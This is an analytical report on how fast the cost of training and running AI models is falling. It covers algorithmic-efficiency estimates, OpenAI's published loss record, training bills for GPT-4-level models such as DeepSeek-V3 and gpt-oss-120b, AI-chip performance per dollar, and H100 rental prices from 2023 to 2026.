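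Byrnes has never trained a language model and describes the analysis as quick work by a non-expert. Byrnes has already revised it once in response to criticism. The first version estimated a gain of only 3- to 5-fold from core methods other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* attributes a gain of about 2-fold to the Muon optimiser alone. It also cites a gain of more than 10-fold on the HellaSwag test among openly documented model families, the earliest from 2021, trained without any text generated by other models. But that gain may include the effect of better data, which Byrnes counts separately.

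Patel and Han measured the effects of better data and better models separately. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, about a quarter of the compute in the January 2026 nanochat run. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were nearly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold.

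| Source | What it covers | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023, transformer included | 2.8× |
| Byrnes | Core learning method since 2018, transformer excluded | up to about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Models only, fixed benchmark score, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.2× |
| Patel and Han | Data only, same runs | 1.5× |
| Patel and Han | Models and data together | 1.9× |
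| Amodei's guess, via Byrnes | A developer's total gains, possibly with hardware | about 4× |

The experimental figures agree fairly well. A combined 1.9-fold reduction a year is a halving every 13 months, which is inside the preprint's interval but near its slow end. It is also close to the reduction in operations for GPT-2, about 1.5-fold a year, or a halving every 19 months. For small models, the experiments directly support a rate between 1.5- and 2-fold a year, but not 3-fold.

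Patel and Han caution against concluding that model research achieved little. Much of it went into making very large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an innovation may save no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, but without it nobody could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's trends page, which was the most prominent listing of the 3-fold figure, no longer includes it. In spring 2026 the page showed algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year. The version updated on 5 November has lines for training compute and chip performance per dollar, but none for algorithmic progress, and it gives no replacement figure. It still mentions software efficiency as one of the forces behind AI progress.

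### OpenAI's loss record

All of this evidence comes from public models, and most of it ends by 2025. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own record as a first step. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of training.

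The chart shows log-perplexity, another name for loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. If log-perplexity drops by 0.1, the probability that the model gives to the right token is about 10% higher on (geometric) average.

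*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the probability OpenAI's models assigned to the actual next token rose, on the average token, by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

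It would be a mistake to conclude that training to a fixed loss is now getting cheaper seven times as fast. The record follows OpenAI's successive models, whose training budgets changed, and a larger budget lowers loss even when the methods stay the same. Over a short period,

fall in loss = s × (doublings of training compute + doublings of compute efficiency)

where s is the amount by which one doubling of compute reduces the loss. Only the second kind of doubling makes a fixed level cheaper. To isolate it, an outsider needs to know both s and the compute behind each model, and the chart gives neither. Raschka would like to see it redrawn with training FLOP along the bottom.

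The chart is equally consistent with efficiency gains of 1.7-fold, 7-fold and 45-fold, depending on s and on how much OpenAI's training compute grew. If s is 0.02, a fall of 0.156 takes 7.8 doublings, or a 223-fold increase in compute and efficiency combined. Efficiency then improved 45-fold if OpenAI's training compute grew 5-fold in a year, as it did for leading models generally, or about 7-fold if the company expanded its runs 30-fold to make up for lost time. If s is 0.05, the same fall takes only 3.1 doublings, and with 5-fold growth in compute, efficiency improved only 1.7-fold.

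If the measurements are sound, steady growth in compute and efficiency cannot explain the acceleration. Under the scaling law, each doubling of compute or efficiency removes a fixed percentage of the remaining error, so steady growth should make the error fall by less each year. A sudden steepening requires a jump in compute or efficiency.

LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump came about because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The timing closely fits METR's break. After that, OpenAI could have used its spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation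 that others must improve on.

If gw is right, neither slope is a good guide to the future, because the steep months depended on the flat years before them. Following METR's two lines from late 2022 to November 2026 gives a total fall of about 0.19, or 0.047 a year. That is only about twice the earlier slope, and part of the fall comes from larger training budgets.

The measurements also have weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to them would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits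 the test sample is small. Because the sample is code, a developer could also lower the loss just by adding more code to the training data.

Other companies' records could help separate a general speed-up from OpenAI's own history. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Kaplan stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

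That stage can change a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A projection for a fixed loss therefore covers only the cost of pretraining. A buyer who wants o3's abilities also has to pay for reinforcement learning, and the rates above don't measure how quickly that gets cheaper.

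OpenAI could settle much of the argument about pretraining by publishing a few more numbers. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. The public data lack such pairs at large scale. GPT-5.2 should have needed about a seventeenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute if the compute for a given loss halves every eight months, and about a third if it halves every 22 months.

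## Training a GPT-4-level model: the original bill and the later ones

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing how much computing power or money it took to train. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value that the chips, servers and network equipment lost during the run. The figure of 2.4-fold yearly growth in the cost of the largest runs comes from the same study.

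Buying that equipment cost far more, about $800 million. Chips remain useful after a run ends, so the team counted only their depreciation during the run toward GPT-4's cost, assuming a chip loses roughly 28% of its value in a year as better ones reach the market. Under their formula, a chip worth $10,000 at the start of a run adds about 37 cents an hour to the run's cost.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the largest runs at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average. At that ratio, GPT-4 would have cost roughly $80 million, within the range of $50 million to $100 million given in *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. Rental rates probably overstate what OpenAI paid, since large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. But the published costs of later models are also based on rental rates, so $80 million is the better starting point for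 a comparison.

The final training run accounted for less than half of the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, which the team put at $90 million, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Across the four models the team studied in depth, hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, and staff, including their equity, made up 29–49%. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was in the same range, the whole project cost about $140 million to $190 million. The staff estimate is rough because the team assumed that a typical contributor, of the 284 OpenAI credited, spent a fifth of their time on the model and cost $330,000 a year.

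### DeepSeek-V3 and other later models

The best-known later training cost estimate is for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

The number of hours is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the chips could have done in those hours at their 16-bit peak speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million hours from a general scaling formula. Its total cost is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes a lower price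 per hour.

The $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek had stated this, but much of the public still took the figure for the cost of developing the model. The figure also depends on unusual skill, and Interconnects estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering well.

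Published figures are enough to estimate the training bill for three other open-weight models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives its training time as 30.84 million H100-hours. For gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours. The small American company Arcee trained Trinity Large, released in January 2026, on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for 33 days, or 1.62 million chip-hours. A B300 costs more to rent than an H100, and the table uses an assumed rate of $5 an hour.

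It is harder to establish whether these models match GPT-4 than what they cost, but two composite scores help. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) lists GPT-4 at 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts GPT-4 at 1.60 on its own scale. For Trinity Large, the available comparison is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% at its release.

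| Model | Date | Chip-hours, final run | Rental bill | Evidence that it matches GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | About $80 million | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | $61.7 million at $2 | At least 25 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.788 million (H800) | $5.6 million at $2 | As good as Llama 3.1 405B or better |
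| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million at $2 | Beats o3-mini, which scores 2.29 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 1.62 million (B300) | $8.1 million at $5 | 87.2% on MMLU, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* |

The evidence on gpt-oss-120b conflicts. Its lead over o3-mini comes from OpenAI's own tests, while *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) measured only 66% on MMLU, far below GPT-4. On the same test, gpt-oss-20b scored 69%, though it is smaller and took almost ten times less training. This is strange, and the way the test was run may partly explain it.

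### The rate depends on the pair

Any two rows of the table give an annual factor:

| From | To | Months | Total fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 14× | 4.6× |
| GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 19× | 3.4× |
| GPT-4 | Trinity Large | 34 | 9.9× | 2.2× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 11× | 320× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 1.3× | 1.5× |

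The 320-fold rate is an accident of timing. Meta used an enormous amount of compute for the quality it got, and DeepSeek released a far more economical model five months later. No one's methods improved 11-fold in that time. Rates calculated from pairs that begin with GPT-4 are steadier because those pairs cover more time, but they still range from 1.2 to 4.6.

Starting from the $40 million estimate would lower the DeepSeek-V3 factor from 4.6 to 3.1 and the gpt-oss-120b factor from 3.4 to 2.5. But that would compare OpenAI's depreciation with other companies' rental prices. All these factors include any gains the developers got from better chips.

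Most of the later models are better than GPT-4, so their developers paid for more capability than the comparison requires. A model that only just matched GPT-4 would have cost less, and the fall would look steeper. For example, if gpt-oss-20b matches GPT-4, its training cost of a little over $420,000 implies that the cost fell by a factor of nearly 9 a year, but the evidence for that match is weaker.

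OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, is a closer match in capability, scoring 1.66 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, but its training cost is much less certain. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost $1.9 million to $19 million on H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. This implies that the cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 17 a year after GPT-4.

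### Amodei's 4-fold estimate

A month after DeepSeek-V3 appeared, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model's low cost fitted the existing trend, which Amodei estimated as a fall in costs of about 4-fold a year. According to Amodei, AI companies regularly find improvements that cut costs by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by a factor of 2, and very occasionally by a factor of 10. Eight 1.2-fold improvements in a year would be enough for a 4-fold fall, since 1.2⁸ is about 4.3.

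Amodei compared DeepSeek-V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train 9 to 12 months earlier. Over that time, the trend would make an equally good model 3 to 4 times cheaper to train. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than Sonnet, enough to account for another factor of 2, so a cost about 8 times lower than Sonnet's would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million (an invented figure, since Amodei gave no exact one), the expected cost would be $3.75 million, and DeepSeek's $5.6 million was somewhat more than that.

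Amodei offers no data set for the 4-fold rate, and the essay defends US export controls on chips. A cheap Chinese model is a weaker argument against those controls if its low cost was to be expected. Still, Amodei could see Anthropic's own training costs, which outsiders could not, and the fall in training cost from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 gives a similar rate.

Amodei also rejects comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, because the $6 million covered one training run and the billions are the companies' total spending. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he valued at about $1 billion.

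### Following the cheapest model at each score

Scher compared many models and found a much faster rate. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, in steps of five points, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute at that score. The weighted average across scores was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median was 16-fold.

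At a score of 20, just below GPT-4's, the rate was 8.6-fold a year. This line is one of the better supported, with eight record-setting models between March 2023 and July 2025. Scher also repeated the analysis using only models whose training compute is known with confidence. That excludes GPT-4, so the line starts in July 2024, the month Llama 3.1 405B was released, and the rate rises to 40-fold. As in the pairs above, starting from an expensive model makes the rate higher.

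Some of the other lines are much less reliable. At a score of 45, the fitted rate is about 30,000-fold a year. That line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that this difference doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement discovered that week.

A commenter on the post objected that the result was mainly due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and that catching up with an inefficient model should count separately from catching up with an efficient one. When Scher recalculated without those two models, the average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that they were the main cause. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the commenter's forecast amounted to about 13-fold.

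Two other objections apply to the GPT-4 level in particular. The index includes tasks that require software tools, which few models were trained to use in early 2023, so GPT-4 scores worse on it than it would on the exams of its own time. Later models may also reach a given score by reasoning at length, which can reduce the training compute they need but makes them more expensive to run. In Scher's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens.

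The *Rosetta Stone* study takes a different approach and finds a slower rate. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The study estimates k as 0.168 and Δb as 0.297, which gives about 6-fold a year.

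The estimate of k comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. When k is smaller, extra compute explains less of the observed progress and better methods explain more. The LLaMA 2 models alone give an estimate of 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20-fold. The full range is 1- to 50-fold. The study also includes a version of Scher's approach, with a median of 10-fold and a range of 2- to 400-fold, but treats it as less reliable.

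Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and arrives at 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It acknowledges that this number looks odd, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have similar designs in many ways, yet 10-fold a year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient.

### Being first and catching up

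Part of the disagreement is about what the rate should measure. Scher's rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after someone first reaches it. Forecasters of the best models instead want to know how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute by using better methods. Estimating this requires guessing what older methods would have achieved with far more compute.

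Catching up is easier because a follower knows that the level is possible and can read some of the methods in published papers, including DeepSeek's. The follower also has better training data, much of it written by other models.

The most direct help is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. By convention, the student's training compute excludes the teacher's. Whoever trains the student does save money, but only because somebody else paid to train the teacher.

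Distillation is probably common among followers, though outsiders can seldom prove it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill it. *LLMs4All* reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss using methods informed by o3 and other stronger internal models. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models.

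The *Rosetta Stone* study tries to exclude distilled models, which may be one reason its rate is lower than Scher's. Scher thinks estimates of the cost of catching up should include them, since followers will use whatever models exist. His view is more useful for a GPT-4-level model in 2026, because several open-weight models are better than GPT-4 and anyone can run them as teachers. But a follower who wants to match the newest closed models depends on access that their owners can restrict.

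### What a newcomer pays besides the final run

A final-run figure is the price of doing everything right the first time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development computing went into the final runs of released models:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
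| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. If the final run made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's spending on R&D compute, its $5.6 million cost would imply a total of $24 million to $56 million. Not all of that total would count toward one model, since some experiments serve later ones. Cottier and colleagues tried to count only the work behind a particular model, and multiplied the cost of the final run by a smaller factor, 1.2 to 4.

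Followers should need fewer experiments than OpenAI, because others have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also drops to 12.2% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide the question.

The fullest public accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its main model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including time lost to unstable machines, or $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

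*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts all the computing used to develop the Olmo 3 series. The final runs for all its models took 1.49 million of about 13.2 million chip-hours, or 11%. Generating synthetic training data took 4.9 million chip-hours, more than three times as many. The synthetic-data hours were on AMD chips in a government supercomputer and aren't equivalent to H100-hours, so 11% is not an exact share of the cost, but it is close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai.

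Buying chips raises the initial cost further. Amodei's valuation works out to about $20,000 a chip, so the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $41 million, seven times the rental bill. The owner can reuse them for the next model but has to pay for them before training the first.

The best figure for a complete small programme comes from the developer of Trinity Large. It spent $20 million in six months on four models, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. GPT-4's development cost 7 to 10 times as much, which implies a fall of 2.0- to 2.2-fold a year over the 34 months between the releases. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate and MMLU is a narrow test of whether the two models are equally capable. But it includes staff and experiments, so it is a safer guide for budgeting a whole programme than the 4.6-fold fall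 to DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

Many organisations could avoid most of this cost by adapting an existing open model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which advises governments on how to obtain a language model, describes this as far more cost-efficient than training from scratch. The government still controls the adapted model, but it does not control the original training data and often cannot inspect it.

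### Frontier runs keep getting more expensive

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million and extended their trend of 2.4-fold growth a year. At the 3.5-fold annual rate on Epoch AI's November 2026 page, the same calculation gives $4.7 billion.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. That is nearly five times the rental estimate for GPT-4, which came out just under two years earlier, so the cost grew 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in total spending on computing higher, at 4-fold a year for Anthropic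 and 3-fold for OpenAI.

Amodei's explanation is that a more capable model is worth so much that companies put every saving into a better one. Followers who want to keep up must also spend more each year. Suppose a company always trains to the level that the best model had reached two years earlier. If the cost of a fixed level falls 4-fold a year, it falls 16-fold in two years, so matching a model that cost $80 million takes $5 million. A year later, the model to match cost 2.4 times as much, or $192 million, and matching it takes $12 million. The company's training bill therefore grows 2.4-fold a year, as fast as the leader's, even though every fixed level is getting cheaper.

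## What a dollar spent on AI chips buys, 2023 to 2026

Later developers trained GPT-4-level models for less partly because each dollar bought more computing. Epoch AI's estimate of that gain, 49% a year, covers 24 kinds of AI chip that companies bought between early 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them:

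performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 at either precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't raise its score.

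Epoch AI's data for each chip give the following averages, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equals 1. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100, and its main chips are the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
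| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024 the average grew by only about 6% a year. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, when most of the switch was complete, it rose by about 2%.

The 49% comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series is flat at the start, climbs in the middle, and is nearly flat at the end. The interval can't be used to predict the effect of the next chip generation, because the data contain only one complete change of generation.

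### Why older estimates are lower

Epoch AI's own estimate in October 2024 was much lower, at around 30% a year (Rahman, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, who found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or rose 32% a year. Another earlier estimate is 37% a year, a doubling in 2.2 years. Hardware accounts for about 1.3-fold a year of the fall in the cost of training GPT-2, which is in the same range.

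One reason for the difference is the method. The older approach treats each chip model as one point on a chart, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does, so a chip that hardly anyone bought counts as much as a bestseller. That shows how fast designs improve, while the newer figure shows how fast purchases improve. The two can differ a lot. In the third quarter of 2024, Google's TPU v6e offered about six times the H100's performance per dollar but accounted for only 0.5% of spending. (The comparison flatters the TPU, because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin.)

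The choice of period matters at least as much. The same sales data give a rate of 6% a year up to mid-2024 and about 100% a year after that. For a projection over many years, 30% to 37% is as defensible as 49%, because the higher rate depends heavily on Blackwell.

### Gains come with new chips

Performance per dollar rose unevenly, so the average growth rate of 49% a year is a poor guide to when to buy. A company that delayed buying H100s from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024 got 11% more performance per dollar, compared with the 65% more it would have got under steady growth. A company that waited another nine months and bought GB300s got 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the one that bought H100s in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 1.35 times under steady growth.

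The H100's performance per dollar rose by only about 8% a year between early 2023 and late 2025, as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further. The gains from new generations varied. In early 2023, the H100 offered 27% more performance per dollar than the older A100. In late 2024, the newly released GB200 offered 91% more than the H100.

The data stop at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, although its trends page still listed 49% in November 2026. They also cover only the chip or module, and in 2026 the servers around the chips became more expensive. 潘's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, gives a price of about $5 million for a rack of 72 GB300s. One cloud executive said this was 10% to 15% above normal, mainly because of storage drives. A customer expected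 to pay about $7 million for a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, which would have to perform at least 1.4 times as well to match the GB300 rack's performance per dollar.

Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that server builders have told large customers to expect further price increases of over 15% on many Nvidia systems shipped from early 2027, because memory has become so expensive. A 15% increase cuts performance per dollar by 13%, which cancels about four months of growth at the average rate.

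### H100 rents fell until late 2025, then rose

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. The rent depends on how scarce chips are as well as on what they cost to buy, so it can rise while chips improve. The longest dated series is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes the middle half of the prices they report. For a one-year H100 contract, these were:

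| Period | Price per chip-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Q2 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| December 2025 | $1.45–2.00 | $1.73 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

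The midpoint rental price fell by 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, far more than the chip's purchase price did. It then rose by 41% in six months, with the largest increases in February and March 2026. A renter in April got 29% less arithmetic per dollar from the same chip than one who signed in October.

H100 rents rose, although most observers had expected them to keep falling as the more cost-efficient Blackwell chips spread. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to growing demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, combined with a memory shortage. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations, which left fewer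 chips to rent. Data-centre space and gas turbines also became more expensive. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but has an interest in it.

Short-term prices did not reflect the shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines contract surveys with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from December to March, even though on-demand H100s (rented without a long commitment) were sold out from February 2026. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the chips sell out before prices rise.

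Posted prices then rose. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates by about 30% on 1 June, and Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of chips by about 20% on 1 July, according to 潘. Nebius then raised its prices for four Nvidia chips by another 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

The H100 rental price recorded by Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, rose again, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The report attributes the rise to companies renting H100s because they couldn't get enough newer chips. The nanochat run that matched GPT-2 in about 24 chip-hours would have cost $65 in early August and $80 in early September. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand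 for open-weight models can keep older chips useful for longer than owners usually assume.

The shortage may have eased since. In EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions in mid-October was well below Ornn's September price, though the two indexes may not be comparable. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, 29% above the transaction price. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

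Averages across different chips are harder still to interpret. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Blackwell chips had barely begun to ship at the start of that period, so much of the rise may reflect a change in which chips were on offer. The price for the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

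The price of renting AI chips can depend more on the length of the contract than on the month. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that cloud companies earn about $40 million a year per megawatt of data-centre capacity on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building that capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt when the cost is spread over five years. Short-term rent therefore mostly reflects scarcity and flexibility, which makes it a poor basis for a long project's budget.

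### Serving depends on memory and links

Peak arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure for training, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units fairly busy, but a poor one for serving. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory the parameters the model uses.

Suppose a model uses 30 billion parameters per token, each stored in one byte, and runs on a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations and read 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. At two operations per parameter, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, so doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would save almost no time.

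Providers reduce the waste by serving many users together, so the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 6 milliseconds and reading the parameters still takes 10. But the chip also keeps a separate record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which it has to read for every new token and can't share between unrelated users. Agents that work for hours build very long records. SemiAnalysis notes that these strain the chip's fast memory, so providers have to move part of them to slower memory or drives and bring them back when needed.

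Large models also don't fit on one chip. The chips that share a model must exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links leave them idle. Large mixture-of-experts models therefore run best on systems such as the GB300 rack, where fast links join 72 chips, but H100s can still be the cheapest choice for some training.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates hardware for serving AI models on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

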